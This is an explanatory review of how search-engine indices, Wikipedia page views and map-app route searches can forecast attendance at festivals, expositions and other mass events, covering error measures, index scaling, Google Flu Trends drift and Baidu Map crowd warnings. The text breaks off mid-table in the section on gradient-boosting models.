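# Online search and social-media attention as predictors of crowd size at mass events

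## What is forecast, and why online attention may run ahead of a crowd

Crowd forecasting for mass events means estimating in advance how many people will come to a festival, fair, match or fireworks display. Forecasters usually work from the calendar, the weather, ticket sales and attendance on earlier dates. More recently, researchers have added data on online interest in an event, such as searches for its name, map-app requests for directions, posts about it and likes on those posts. A count or index of this interest is an *attention signal*. If it changes before attendance does, it is a *leading indicator*, and forecasters can try to use it. How useful it is depends on the *forecast horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the moment being forecast. For event crowds, the horizon ranges from one hour to about four weeks.

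### Kinds of event, and what people decide in advance

Ticketing makes the largest difference to what anyone knows about attendance beforehand. The organiser of a concert with numbered seats knows the hall's capacity and how many tickets have sold, but not how many buyers will stay at home or how many people will turn up to buy at the door. A fireworks display over a harbour has no ticket sales and no fixed capacity. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Event-aware analysis of cross-city visitor flows using large language models*, write that local authorities struggle to estimate visitor numbers because people do not always book before the day and some events sell no tickets. They add that several events can fall on the same day and compound one another's effect.

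When an event runs for weeks or months, total attendance may be fairly predictable while daily attendance is not, because each visitor picks a day and may change it. The 2025 world exposition in Osaka ran for six months and drew about 29.0 million visitors, with a peak of more than 228,000 in one day (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Place with Intention*). But after the first week of a long event, forecasters have a week of counts from the same gates, whereas an annual one-night festival gives them one number a year.

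Practice differs between cities, but the decisions that depend on a forecast typically fall roughly like this:

| Time before the event | Organiser | Transport operator | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month | Hires stewards, first-aid staff and toilets | Plans extra services and crew rosters | Draft the traffic plan and ask other districts for officers |
| A week | Settles staff numbers and opening hours | Announces shuttle buses and later last trains | Fix road closures and the number of officers on duty |
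| A day | Moves staff between gates, adjusts food orders | Puts spare trains and crews on standby | Change where officers stand |
| An hour | Opens more gates or halts entry | Sends out the spare trains, shuts a crowded station entrance | Redirect people or close a street |

Even an excellent forecast made an hour ahead comes too late to arrange a shuttle bus. In their review of earlier work, Wang and colleagues distinguish such short-term forecasts from those made days ahead. Studies that predict the next hour's passengers mostly count posts with a location tag near the venue, and the people who write those posts have often already arrived. Several days ahead, nobody is at the venue yet, so the forecaster has to look for posts that advertise the event or describe an earlier visit, wherever they were posted from.

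### What counts as attendance

At most large events nobody observes attendance itself. Each source of data counts something close to it.

Gate counts come closest to measuring actual attendance. At Osaka, each entry record included the time to the minute, the gate and the ticket type. But the total still depends on who is counted: it is 29.0 million with holders of accreditation passes and 25.6 million without them. Gate counts also exclude everyone who watches from outside the fence, and entries alone do not show how many people are inside at a given moment. Gergaud and Ginsburgh (2019) point out in *Using Google Trends to Evaluate Cultural Events* that festivals spread over a town are harder to count, because guests wander from one performance to the next for days. The same person may then be counted several times.

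Phone data can be used to estimate crowds in places that have no gate. A network operator or app company estimates how many devices are in an area and scales the figure up to the whole population. The estimate misses people who carry no phone or have switched off location sharing, and it includes residents, waiters and passers-by who are not there for the event. Counts of passengers leaving a station also include people who are not attending, such as commuters, and they omit everyone who walks, cycles or drives. Researchers often subtract the count from an ordinary day, but the result is only as accurate as their estimate of what the count would have been without the event.

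Border arrivals measure an event's crowd even less directly. Wang and colleagues forecast the daily number of visitors from mainland China who enter Hong Kong, a count that excludes local attendees and includes shoppers and business travellers. These arrivals averaged 216,600 a day in 2017, so a concert that draws 2,000 people across the border would add less than 1% to the daily total. A model of border arrivals can therefore detect a New Year fireworks display far more easily than a mid-sized concert, however good its data on online attention.

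### Baselines and error measures

A forecast needs a baseline for comparison. In *What Can Search Predict?* (2009), Sharad Goel, then a researcher at Yahoo, imagines a method that predicts with 97% accuracy whether it will be cloudy in Cold Bay, Alaska. Cold Bay has only about ten sunny days a year, so predicting "cloudy" every day would be just as accurate.

The forecast without the attention signal is the *baseline*, and the gain over it is what matters. For daily attendance the simplest baseline copies the count from the same weekday last week. A slightly better one is an autoregression, a regression of a series on its own past values:

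y(t) = a + b₁ · y(t−1) + b₇ · y(t−7) + e(t)

Here y(t) is attendance on day t, e(t) is the error, and the forecaster estimates a, b₁ and b₇ from past data. With a = 2,000, b₁ = 0.5 and b₇ = 0.4, a count of 20,000 yesterday and 30,000 a week ago gives a forecast of 24,000. Yang and colleagues' findings from Osaka support these lags. Daily attendance there correlated most strongly with attendance the day before and, in general, next most strongly with attendance on the same weekday a week earlier. But a forecaster may use only what is known at the *information cut-off*, which is when the forecast is made. For a Saturday two weeks away, neither count exists yet. A one-off event has no count from the week before, so the baseline has to come from earlier editions or similar events.

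Three measures of error recur in this literature. The mean absolute error, or MAE, is the average size of the misses, in visitors. Percentage error divides each miss by the true count before averaging. R-squared compares the squared errors with those of a forecaster who always gives the average of the true counts: it is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts no better than that average, and negative for worse ones. Suppose a riverside site has four days of forecasts, and a storm hits on the last:

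| Day | Visitors | Forecast | Error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 20,000 | 22,000 | 2,000 | 10% |
| Friday | 30,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 | 10% |
| Saturday | 50,000 | 45,000 | 5,000 | 10% |
| Sunday (storm) | 100 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000% |

The MAE is 2,750 visitors. The average percentage error was 10% before Sunday, but Sunday raised it to 257.5%, even though that day had the smallest miss of the four in visitors. Percentage error divides each miss by actual attendance, so forecasting 1,000 people too many is a 2% error for a crowd of 50,000 but a 1,000% error for a crowd of 100. If nobody had come, the percentage would be undefined. R-squared is 0.97 because attendance differs so much between days that the misses are small in comparison.

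For someone deciding how many trains to run, MAE is the most direct of these measures. A model can get a high R-squared just by learning that Saturdays are busier than Tuesdays. Wang and colleagues report an R-squared above 85% on test data for Hong Kong, which is a good fit, but that figure alone does not show how much social media contributes. Running the same model without the posts would show the difference.

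### Why attention may come first

The most obvious reason online attention may run ahead of a crowd is that people plan their visits, looking up the programme, the opening hours and the last train home. Du and Hsieh (2023), in *Leveraging Online Search Data as a Source of Marketing Insights*, name two conditions for searches to help a forecast: enough time must pass between the search and the act, and the share of searches that turn into acts must stay stable. Both have to be measured. To show how to find the lead, they compared weekly searches for Covid symptoms in Houston with new hospital admissions. The correlation was 0.72 within the same week, 0.79 with admissions one week later, and 0.29 with admissions five weeks later, so searches led admissions by about a week. For events, the lead should vary with the effort of going, since a family that needs a hotel has to plan earlier than a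 local who can decide that afternoon whether to see the fireworks.

A common cause can produce the same pattern without any planning. An advertisement or news story can prompt people to search that evening and to attend the event some days later. *The Carryover Effect of Newspaper Reports on a Mega Event* (2014) estimates that a newspaper report's effect on daily attendance at the 2012 world exposition in Yeosu, South Korea, grew until the fourth day after publication, then shrank, and ended around the eighth. If readers searched for the exposition on the day they read about it, searches would have led attendance by several days even if nobody who searched ever went.

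Online attention can also make a crowd larger. Wang and colleagues draw on marketing research to describe two ways this can happen. Promotional posts make more people aware of an event, and posts by people who have been there act as an endorsement. These endorsements are part of *word of mouth*, which is what attendees tell others and its effect on later attendance.

A forecaster doesn't need to know which of these is at work unless publicity departs from its usual course. Suppose 10,000 searches for a fair normally go with 2,000 visitors. A television item about a celebrity guest then brings in another 10,000 searches from curious viewers, of whom 200 come. A model using the old ratio forecasts 4,000 visitors, but only 2,200 arrive.

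The planning link holds up best when publicity changes, because people need directions and opening times however they heard of the event. It holds fully only for signals that curiosity alone rarely produces, such as route searches, in which people ask a map or transit app how to reach a named place. Searches for the event's name come from both planners and onlookers, and publicity changes the proportions. The link through a common cause is the most vulnerable, since the old relation between searches and visitors may vanish if the organiser moves the budget from television to posters in stations. The persuasion link falls between the two, because posts can go on persuading people, but a burst of bought likes raises the count without convincing anybody. Forecasters who know the publicity schedule often do better to include it in the model directly. The Yeosu study did this with discounted tickets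 and found that they were associated with about 27,000 additional visitors a day.

### The gap between intention and attendance

People who sincerely plan to attend an event may still not go. Lee, Mjelde and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating the intention–behavior gap associated with a mega event*, measured this gap for the same Expo in Yeosu with a national survey of 2,015 people. They found that about half of the respondents who had intended to go did, and that the share was larger among those with stronger intentions.

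A model can correct for a gap of this size if the share of intentions that turn into visits is stable and there are past data to learn it from. The forecast suffers when that share changes, for example because of rain or a rise in hotel prices. Yeosu's figure of one half does not carry over to other events, since people can choose among many days to visit an expo but have only one evening to see a fireworks display. The finding about strength probably applies more widely. It suggests that actions requiring some effort, such as reserving a ticket for a given day, should predict attendance better than likes do.

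Gergaud and Ginsburgh accept that some people who search for a cultural event never come, and assume that this hardly biases the results. That assumption is safe only if the share who stay away is similar across the places or years being compared, and their own data give some reason to doubt it. In eleven European Capitals of Culture, searches from within the country were about 9 points above their earlier level during the title year and about 11 points above that level two years later, on an index with a maximum of 100. Either visitors kept coming after the festivities or only the interest lasted, and search data cannot show which.

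### Where the idea came from

The use of searches as a stand-in for intentions took hold in economics, at first to estimate current conditions rather than forecast future ones. Official figures on car sales or tourism appear weeks after the month they describe, while counts of searches are available almost at once. Varian and Choi (2009), in the Google post *Predicting the Present with Google Trends*, proposed to "lower the bar and just try to predict the present". In the full paper, which has the same title, Choi and Varian (2011) modelled monthly visitor arrivals in Hong Kong from nine countries as one of their examples. They used the previous month's arrivals, the figure from a year before, and an index of searches for Hong Kong as a destination in the first two weeks of the month. R-squared averaged 73.3%, excluding Japan, where the fit was poor. They fitted and judged this model on the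 same data, so the figure does not show how well it would forecast.

Their out-of-sample tests gave mixed results. Adding search data cut the mean absolute error of car sales forecasts from 6.34% to 5.66%. It raised the error for new unemployment claims from 3.37% to 3.68% overall, but lowered it from 3.98% to 3.44% during the 2007 to 2009 recession. Past values are enough to forecast a series while it runs smoothly, and search data helped most when the series changed direction.

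Researchers soon began using searches to forecast future outcomes as well as estimate current ones. In *Predicting consumer behavior with Web search*, Goel, Hofman and colleagues (2010) forecast the opening-weekend revenue of films, the first-month sales of video games and the chart positions of songs, days or weeks ahead. An opening weekend resembles a mass event in that it has a fixed date, a publicity campaign and no attendance history of its own. Search counts predicted all three outcomes well, but by Goel's own summary, baselines built from other public data often did better alone than searches alone. Adding searches to those baselines produced gains that ranged from modest to dramatic. For influenza, the best-known success of search data at the time, the group found only a modest gain over a simple autoregression. At Google, Choi and Liu (2011), in *Reading tea leaves in the tourism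 industry*, asked whether searches could predict future tourism on Florida's Gulf coast after the oil spill, since travellers start their research weeks or months ahead.

Varian (2023), in *Nowcasting with Google Trends*, counted more than 3,000 citations of his paper with Choi. In *Expanding the scope of reproducibility research through data analysis replications* (Hofman, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), students repeated Choi and Varian's analysis and got qualitatively similar results, though not the same numbers. When they extended the data over a longer period, the predictions became less accurate.

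## Search-volume indices such as Google Trends and the Baidu Index

Choi and Varian took their figures on searches for Hong Kong from Google Trends, a free website that charts how often people search for a term on Google. The site gives a *search-volume index*, a rescaled measure of how common the searches were, not the number of searches. The same week can have an index of 80 in one download and 20 in the next, so anyone relating searches to visitors needs to know how Google calculates it.

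### From a typed query to a published number

Suppose someone searches for the start time of a harbour fireworks display. According to Google's help page on Trends data, the company works from a sample of searches, because the full record would take too long to process. It leaves out repeated searches by the same person within a short time, and most automated ones. It then divides the number of searches for the term by the number of all searches from the same place and period. Finally, it rescales these shares so that the largest one in the download becomes 100, and the website rounds them to whole numbers:

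s(t) = searches for the term in week t ÷ all searches in week t

index(t) = 100 · s(t) ÷ (largest s in the download)

The table shows what this does to the fireworks, which take place in the fourth week.

| Week | Searches per million | Index, downloaded after week 3 | Index, downloaded after week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| 4 | 200 | – | 100 |

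A model cannot mix values from the two downloads, because their scales differ. If week 3 brought 16,000 people to the harbour, each of its 80 points in the first download represents 200 visitors. Applying that ratio to week 3's 20 points in the second download would give a forecast of only 4,000. Rescaling does not change the ratios between weeks, so week 3 is 80% of week 2 in both downloads. A forecaster can therefore fit the model on a single download that ends at the information cut-off, then download the data again and refit the model for the next forecast.

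Rounding does more damage, mostly in the weeks before an event, when forecasters need detail. Interest in a one-day event peaks on or around the day, and scaling to that peak pushes the earlier weeks' values towards zero. If the peak is 1,000 searches per million, weeks with 6 and 14 per million have exact values of 0.6 and 1.4. The website shows both as 1, although interest has more than doubled. A download that ends before the event avoids this, because its peak is much lower.

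Dividing by all searches also means that the index can fall even when interest in an event hasn't. If a city's residents make 50,000 searches for a fair out of a billion in total, the share is 50 per million. In an election week, the total might rise to 1.25 billion, and the same 50,000 searches would give a share of 40 per million, a fifth lower.

Google Trends is also less reliable for small events, because random variation is proportionally larger in small samples. If Google's sample contains 25 searches for a village fair on a typical day, chance alone moves that count by about 5, or 20%. With 2,500 searches, it moves the count by about 50, or 2%. Google publishes a zero for terms that very few people search for, so a zero does not mean that nobody searched. Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy, and warns that isolated spikes in a little-searched term may not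 reflect real searches. For many local fairs, the index may be mostly zeros and noise until a few days before opening.

### Choosing terms and places

People search for the same event under several names and in several languages. For the Wagner festival in Bayreuth, Gergaud and Ginsburgh recommend a query that adds up five English and German phrases, among them "Bayreuther Festspiele" and "Wagner Festival", and subtracts "Richard Wagner", presumably to exclude searches about the composer rather than the festival. Place names can also be ambiguous. Gergaud and Ginsburgh left Mons, a European Capital of Culture in 2015, out of their data because its Flemish name, Bergen, is also the Dutch word for mountains. Plzeň, the other capital that year, shares its name with a beer.

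Google Trends lets users choose a topic instead of a search term. A topic groups different wordings that Google's software assigns to the same subject, so it can include searches that misspell a festival's name or write it in another alphabet. But outsiders cannot see which searches a topic includes. An exact term is easier to check, though it misses people who phrase their search differently. For a festival with a distinctive name, a forecaster can easily compare the topic and term series. If the two diverge in the weeks before earlier editions, the forecaster needs to find out why.

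The user also chooses which regions' searches to include. That would be the host city for a local crowd, or the regions visitors travel from for a festival that fills hotels.

Regional scores are easy to misread because Google divides each region's searches by that region's own total. In Gergaud and Ginsburgh's data on San Sebastián, a European Capital of Culture in 2016, Andorra scores 100 and Spain 93. Andorra has about 80,000 inhabitants and Spain nearly 50 million, so Spain must have produced hundreds of times more searches. Gergaud and Ginsburgh nevertheless label these scores as relative numbers of visitors. They do the same for French music festivals, where the Paris region scores 23 for the festival in Aix-en-Provence and Provence scores 100. The Paris region has more than twice as many inhabitants as Provence, so if people in both search equally often, it produced about half as many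 searches for the festival, rather than the quarter that the scores suggest. To estimate where visitors will come from, a forecaster should multiply each score by the region's population or, better, by its number of internet users.

A category filter can remove some irrelevant searches. In *Predicting Tourism Demand in Indonesia Using Google Trends Data*, Hasyyati, Indriani and Lestari (2022) compared searches made in Australia, Indonesia and Singapore for "flights to Indonesia". The Indonesian series fluctuated wildly until 2010, and the Singaporean series fluctuated wildly throughout 2004–2017. Restricting the search to Google's travel category reduced the fluctuations, but those in Singapore persisted. Hasyyati and colleagues suggest this may be because Singapore is close to Indonesia. If few people searched for that exact phrase, sampling noise would also explain the fluctuations, since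 it is largest in small counts.

Researchers usually have to combine several search terms into one predictor. Hasyyati and colleagues took a simple average of their series, which gives each term the same weight at its peak. If a fair's name peaks at 10,000 searches a day and "fair parking" at 100, both peaks equal 100 index points, so 100 parking searches count as much as 10,000 searches for the name. Gergaud and Ginsburgh avoided this by joining their terms with a plus sign, which makes Google add up the searches before scaling them. But equal weights may forecast better in this example, because few people search for parking unless they plan to attend.

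A regression can instead give each search term its own weight and lead time, perhaps three weeks for hotels and one day for opening hours. This requires data from many past dates, because with hundreds of candidate terms and only a handful of earlier editions, some terms will match past crowd sizes by coincidence.

Search indices miss people who don't search, whichever terms are chosen. Hasyyati and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier research that regular visitors to a place, and people who visit friends or family there, may search less. A village fair that draws the same people every year could be full despite very few Google searches. A change of headliner that draws newcomers would raise searches more than it raises attendance.

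### Daily data, overlapping windows and repeated downloads

Weekly data are less noisy than daily data, but they hide short leads. If people look up a fair on Thursday and go on Saturday, the search and the visit fall in the same week, and a weekly series shows no lead. Tierney and Pan (2011) compared daily and weekly data when relating visits to the website of the tourist office in Charleston, South Carolina, to Google searches for seven keywords between January 2008 and March 2009. Switching from daily to weekly data changed the size of the estimated effects and possibly their statistical significance. The scatter around the estimates also went from smaller than expected under their Poisson model to far larger. They modelled website visits, not attendance, but the differences come from how Google aggregates and scales its data, which is the same for festival searches.

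The definition of a day can also differ. Google's charts use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) for periods of 30 days or more and the user's local time for periods of a week or less. At 8 a.m. on Saturday in Osaka, it is still Friday in UTC, so if someone looks up the world exposition then and goes that day, the daily data date the search to Friday. Without a time-zone correction, a model would show a lead of one day when the real lead was a few hours.

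The Google Trends website gives daily values only for fairly short periods, so forecasters who want several years of daily data must join downloads that overlap, using the overlap to put them on one scale. Suppose the shared weeks average 20 in the first download and 50 in the second. Multiplying the second download by 0.4 (20/50) makes the two averages agree, and its peak of 100 becomes 40.

The method works badly when search volume is low in the overlapping weeks. If those weeks show 2 in one download and 50 in the other, the ratio is 0.04, but the 2 may have been rounded from anything between 1.5 and 2.5. The second download's peak could then be anywhere between 3 and 5 on the first one's scale. Errors also accumulate with each join. With ten joins and an independent error of 5% in each, the typical error by the end of the series is about 16%. The ratio is much more stable if the overlap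 includes a busy period, such as the previous edition of the festival.

Google (2025) announced an interface that lets programs request Trends data (an API) and avoids this problem. It applies one scale to all requests, so a user can download the latest week and attach it to older data. The values still measure relative interest, not numbers of searches. The interface covers the last 1,800 days, and its data end two days before the present. A forecaster working a week before an annual festival can therefore use data from four earlier editions. A forecast made on Friday for Saturday can use data only up to Wednesday, so it misses searches by people who decide at the last moment.

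In 2026 Google was still testing the interface with a limited group of developers, who had to apply for access. The website remained open to everyone and compared up to eight terms at a time.

Averaging repeated downloads can reduce sampling noise. If each download draws on a fresh sample, the average of four has half the sampling error of one, though errors that all the downloads share remain. Averaging also helps to stabilise the scale, because noise in the peak affects every other value. If chance makes the peak 10% too high, the rest of the series comes out about 9% too low. In a test on past events, though, the forecaster should average only as many downloads as a live forecast could use, because a cleaner series would make searches look more useful than they would have been at the cut-off.

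### Baidu, Naver and Wikipedia

Google's index works best where most people use Google. *Forecasting Chinese tourist volume with search engine data*, published in 2014, compared data from Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu as predictors of visitor numbers in the island province of Hainan. Adding either engine's data to a model based on past visitor numbers made the forecasts significantly more accurate. Baidu's data helped more, which fits its larger market share in China. For an event with an international crowd, it may therefore be better to use data from the most popular engine in each visitor's home country, such as Baidu for mainland China and Google for most of Europe.

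The Baidu Index is not capped at 100, so a later peak does not change earlier values, and the joining problem largely disappears. However, its values are weighted search frequencies, so a value of 5,000 does not mean that 5,000 people searched. Naver, a South Korean search engine, sets the peak to 100, as Google does.

Wikipedia publishes free daily counts of views for each article. Because these are actual counts, they are the easiest of the four to join and compare. But many local events have no article, and the counts for a language edition do not show which city its readers live in. People also have little reason to check an encyclopedia for opening times, so page views are likely to reflect more curiosity and less planning than searches for parking or tickets.

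### Conventions, mega-events and a castle

Some of the studies closest to mass events forecast monthly totals for a whole city. In *Optimizing demand forecasting for business events tourism*, Jung, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used search data to forecast convention attendance in Las Vegas and Macau, with monthly and quarterly figures. They compared several models, including Prophet, which adds up a trend, seasonal cycles and holiday effects, and long short-term memory, a neural network that processes a series step by step and carries information forward. Prophet forecast better than the neural networks.

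The likely reason is the small amount of data. Ten years of monthly figures provide only 120 observations, while a neural network has to estimate many parameters. The result ranks the models but does not measure how much search data contributes to the forecasts. Other forecasters can learn more from the search terms that Jung and colleagues found useful, which covered convention facilities, conventions or exhibitions, and transport.

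Zhang, Zhang and Xue (2024), in *Mitigating the disturbances of events on tourism demand forecasting*, studied how to forecast tourism when mega-events or crises disrupt its normal pattern. Their deep-learning model for Beijing and Sanya, a beach resort on Hainan, used searches about travel to represent people's plans and searches about events to represent disturbances to those plans. In their tests on monthly data, the model forecast tourist arrivals accurately, and they credit event searches with adding predictive power.

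Separating the two kinds of search makes sense because a surge of interest in an event can go with more visitors or fewer. Searches rise during an epidemic as well as around an opening ceremony, but only the ceremony fills hotels. Even a welcome mega-event can keep ordinary tourists away by raising prices. A model of a city's arrivals therefore needs a different relation between searches and arrivals for each type of event, which is difficult to estimate when each type occurs only a few times. Organisers of a single festival have a milder version of this problem, for instance when searches jump because a headliner has cancelled.

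Neither study's results apply directly to the decisions that stewards and train operators make. A monthly forecast may show that August will be busy, but it cannot show that the Saturday of a fireworks display will be busier than the following Tuesday.

*Tourism Forecasting and Environment* (2024) combined visitor records from Edinburgh Castle with the Google Trends index for the castle. Attractions became more popular around major events, and searches gave some indication of how many people to expect. These preliminary results came from a week-long study group in July 2023, at which researchers worked on problems from industry. ICMS's brief for the group, also titled *Tourism Forecasting and Environment*, lists other data, including event listings, hotel occupancy, rail journeys and searches on the travel site Skyscanner.

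Those data covered roughly 2018 to 2022, which includes the pandemic. Searches and visits both collapsed when attractions closed and recovered when they reopened, so the correlation over the whole period would be high even if search volume did not help predict how visits differ between normal August weeks. Edinburgh's largest festivals also take place in August, at the height of the tourist season. To show that searches improve predictions, a model that includes them would have to outperform one that includes the month and the festival dates but no search data.

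Gergaud and Ginsburgh proposed using search volume instead of attendance figures for festivals, to restrain consultants' inflated claims about the benefits of cultural events. They did not test searches against visitor counts. Their data do show that interest can be very local. Domestic searches for the Capitals of Culture rose, but worldwide searches showed no statistically significant increase, so an organiser relying on the worldwide index would have missed the rise at home.

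The best evidence at the right time scale comes from Mount Longhu, a scenic area in China. *Forecasting daily attraction demand using big data from search engines and social media*, by Tian, Yang and colleagues, forecasts daily arrivals there one to seven days ahead, using data from 2018 and 2019. Search data reduced the error substantially, while data from three Chinese social-media platforms had very limited value. Unlike most mass events, the mountain is open all year, which gives the model hundreds of days to learn from, but its visitors choose which day to go, as visitors to a long fair do.

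Search data do not always improve forecasts. In *Search query and tourism forecasting during the pandemic*, Yang, Fan and colleagues forecast daily tourism in 74 countries in 2020 and found that Google Trends data generally did not improve accuracy, although they could help in some countries. In Spain, Cebrian and Domenech (2024), in *Is it possible for Google Trends to forecast rural tourism?*, found that models with Google data did no better than traditional time-series models.

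Two differences may explain much of this contrast. Someone who searches for a particular mountain probably wants to go there, whereas rural tourism covers thousands of villages, too many for a small set of search terms to capture. Also, in 2020, governments closed borders and restricted travel, so many people who searched could not go. On both counts, a named festival on a fixed date is more like Mount Longhu than the Spanish countryside. This is a reason to expect some gain from using search data, but the size of the gain for a mountain is not a reliable estimate of the gain for a music festival.

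### Google Flu Trends and the drift in search behaviour

The main objection to search data is that the number of visitors per search changes over time. Visitors may learn the route and stop looking it up, or the organiser may launch an app that replaces many searches. *Tourism demand forecasting and tourists search behavior* (2021) found such a change in China, where tourists searched differently on Baidu once 4G became common. Searches still improved forecasts, and mobile searches were especially useful between 2014 and 2019. A model based on desktop searches would have covered a shrinking share of the public.

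Google Flu Trends is the best-known example of the effects of drift. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The first model used 45 search terms whose frequency had tracked the official rate. Its estimates were available sooner than the official figures, which took a week or more to appear.

In the winter of 2012–13, Google's flu estimates reached more than double the official rate. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from official figures that were already three weeks old would have been more accurate. Critics blamed changes to Google's products as well as alarming news about flu. The search engine had begun to suggest searches for treatments to people who looked up flu, and the model may have counted their extra clicks as extra illness. Google revised the model in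 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015.

Defenders of search data replied that Google had used its data badly. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, constantly refitted their model to reflect the current relation between Google's estimates and the official flu rate. Compared with a baseline that used only past flu rates, adding Google's estimates cut the mean absolute error on new data by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the period used to fit the model. Google's own flu team took part in another attempt to improve the estimates. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, improved the selection of search terms, allowed for nonlinear effects and added the past flu rates that the original estimates had lacked.

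Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argued that Google's estimates should be judged by whether they came closer to the final official flu rate than the first official release did. Earlier critics had compared the estimates with the final rate alone, but that rate was available only weeks later, after late reports had come in, and health authorities had to act on the first, incomplete release. Google still did worse than that release. Its mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) was about 2.5 times as large when the 2012–13 season was excluded, and more than 30 times as large in that season.

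They then corrected Google's estimates with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. For each week, the model received the three latest official rates and Google's estimates for that week and the three weeks before. If Google's recent estimates had been too high, the model could learn to lower the next one. This cut the mean squared error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, and the corrected estimates were more accurate than the first official release. The root mean squared error, which is in the same units as the rates, fell by about 25% and 55%. Adding the corrected estimates also improved forecasts one to four weeks ahead in every season and in all but two of the regions.

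The repair thus depends on a steady supply of recent outcomes, such as the daily gate counts at a six-month exposition. Suppose that last year a fair drew 20,000 visitors a day when its share of searches was 50 per million, or 400 visitors for each search per million. This year the share is 60 per million on opening day, so the model forecasts 24,000 visitors. Only 19,200 come, so the current ratio is 320. Using 320 for the second day corrects most of the drift, unless something else, such as rain, made opening day unusual.

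An annual fireworks display lasts one day, so its organisers learn the new ratio of searches to attendance only after the crowd has gone home, and the ratio may change again by the next year. They could pool data from similar events in the same city, using a spring display to update the forecast for the summer one. This works if search habits change in the same way for both events, which is plausible when Google changes its search page but less so when one event changes its publicity. Researchers have constantly refitted models of monthly visitor numbers at British museums, where new attendance figures arrive all year round.

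Kandula and Shaman found that Google's flu estimates tended to have larger errors in states with fewer inhabitants. They suggest this may be because Google reports zeros for rare search terms. Refitting a model cannot recover search data that Google never published, so this problem is more likely to affect forecasts for a county fair than for a national one.

### AI answers and changing searches

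Chatbots and AI-written search results may be a new source of drift, because they can reduce the number of searches per visitor. Someone going to a festival used to search separately for the programme, the parking and the last train, but can now get all three answers by asking one question.

Some AI products run their own searches to answer a question, which could instead inflate the index. According to Google's help page, Trends filters out such searches when they come from Google's AI Mode, a conversational form of search, or from AI Overviews, the generated summaries above ordinary results. This filtering does not correct for the searches that people no longer type.

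The index divides searches for a term by all searches, so it falls only when searches for the term drop by a larger percentage than searches overall. Suppose a city's searches drop 10%, from 1 billion to 900 million, because people turn to chatbots. If searches for its festival also drop 10%, from 50,000 to 45,000, their share stays at 50 per million and the index does not change. If festival searches instead drop 30%, to 35,000, the share falls to about 39 per million, and a model that assumes a fixed ratio of visitors to search share will forecast 22% fewer visitors than before. Wikipedia's page views are raw counts, so they would show even a uniform 10% decline in full.

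Searches for events could plausibly fall disproportionately, because people planning a day out have several small questions that a chatbot can answer together. Organisers with reliable gate counts can check for this by dividing attendance by search share for each edition. If the ratio rises year after year while the event and its publicity stay much the same, people are searching less for each visit, and the oldest editions should count for less in the model. The check needs search data on a constant scale, such as the one in Google's new interface, because differences in scale between separate downloads from the website would also change the ratio.

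## Route searches in map and transit apps

People rarely look up a route out of curiosity alone, and unlike searches for an event's name, route searches often include a date and time of travel. Anno, Tsubouchi and Shimosaka (2020), in *Advance Prediction of Abnormal Congestion Using GPS Location Histories and Rail Transfer Searches*, give an example record from Yahoo! JAPAN's transit search. At 8:24 on 11 December 2019, a user asked for a route from Shibuya to Shinjuku, two districts of Tokyo, arriving at 10:20 the next day. A forecaster can add up all requests for the same place and hour to see where and when these users plan to be, which Google Trends data do not show.

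The number of route searches can differ from the number of visitors because regulars know the way and don't search, one parent may search for a family of four, and someone choosing between Saturday and Sunday may look up both. Many users also leave the departure time blank, so the app fills in the current time. These users may be about to leave, or they may only want to know how long the journey takes. Researchers who forecast a week ahead discard these searches, but the searches can still be useful for a warning a few hours ahead.

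### Baidu Map and the Shanghai crush

On New Year's Eve 2014, a crush on the Bund, Shanghai's riverfront promenade, killed 36 people and injured 49. In *Early Warning of Human Crowds Based on Query Data from Baidu Map*, Zhou, Pei and Wu (2016) investigated whether map searches could have been used to warn of the crush. They worked at Baidu, whose map app had more than 70% of the Chinese market. For each hour, they counted searches with a destination on the Bund and measured the crowd by the number of users whose app reported a position there. On the night of the crush, that number reached about nine times its peak on the other days of that week.

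On about 80% of days in 2014, searches peaked at least an hour before the user count did, and on more than half of days at least two hours before. At the Forbidden City in Beijing, the lead was mostly two or three hours. A useful warning requires unusually many searches to come before an unusually large crowd, and these leads are weak evidence of that because they come mostly from ordinary days. If people usually look up the Bund in the afternoon and stroll there in the evening, a forecaster could predict the evening peak from the time of day, without search data.

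Zhou and colleagues tested this with a warning line. They took the highest hourly number of searches on each day of a year, converted these 365 peaks to logarithms, and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ. In numbers of searches, the line is

warning line = exp(μ + α · σ)

where the operator chooses α. When the searches in any hour reach the line, the rule predicts an abnormal crowd one to three hours later. A crowd counts as abnormal if the number of app users passes a line of its own, calculated in the same way with α fixed at 3.

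Suppose μ corresponds to a daily peak of 1,000 searches an hour and σ is 0.3. The warning line is about 1,820 searches with α = 2 and about 2,460 with α = 3, so an evening with 2,000 searches sets off the alarm only with α = 2. Zhou and colleagues found that raising the line at six places in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing reduced false alarms but missed more crowds. Police would probably choose a fairly low line, since a few idle officers are better than a crush, but if it is too low they will learn to ignore the alarm.

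The error rates must come from very few crowds. If the logarithms were exactly normally distributed, a place's value would exceed the mean by more than three standard deviations about once every two years. Zhou and colleagues also chose the six places because of events they already knew about, including the crush, a match between Real Madrid and AC Milan, and several concerts. The test therefore cannot show how often the rule would raise false alarms if a city applied it to hundreds of squares, parks and stations.

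Their second method forecasts the user count one hour ahead with gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. They trained a separate model for each place on the 60 days before its event. Each model had 47 inputs:

| Input | Number |
|---|---|
| App users in each of the last four hours | 4 |
| App users at the same hour on each of the last seven days | 7 |
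| Searches in each of the last two hours | 2 |
| Searches between 8 p.m. and midnight the day before | 1 |
| Hour of the day | 24 |
| Day of the week, weekend, public holiday | 9 |

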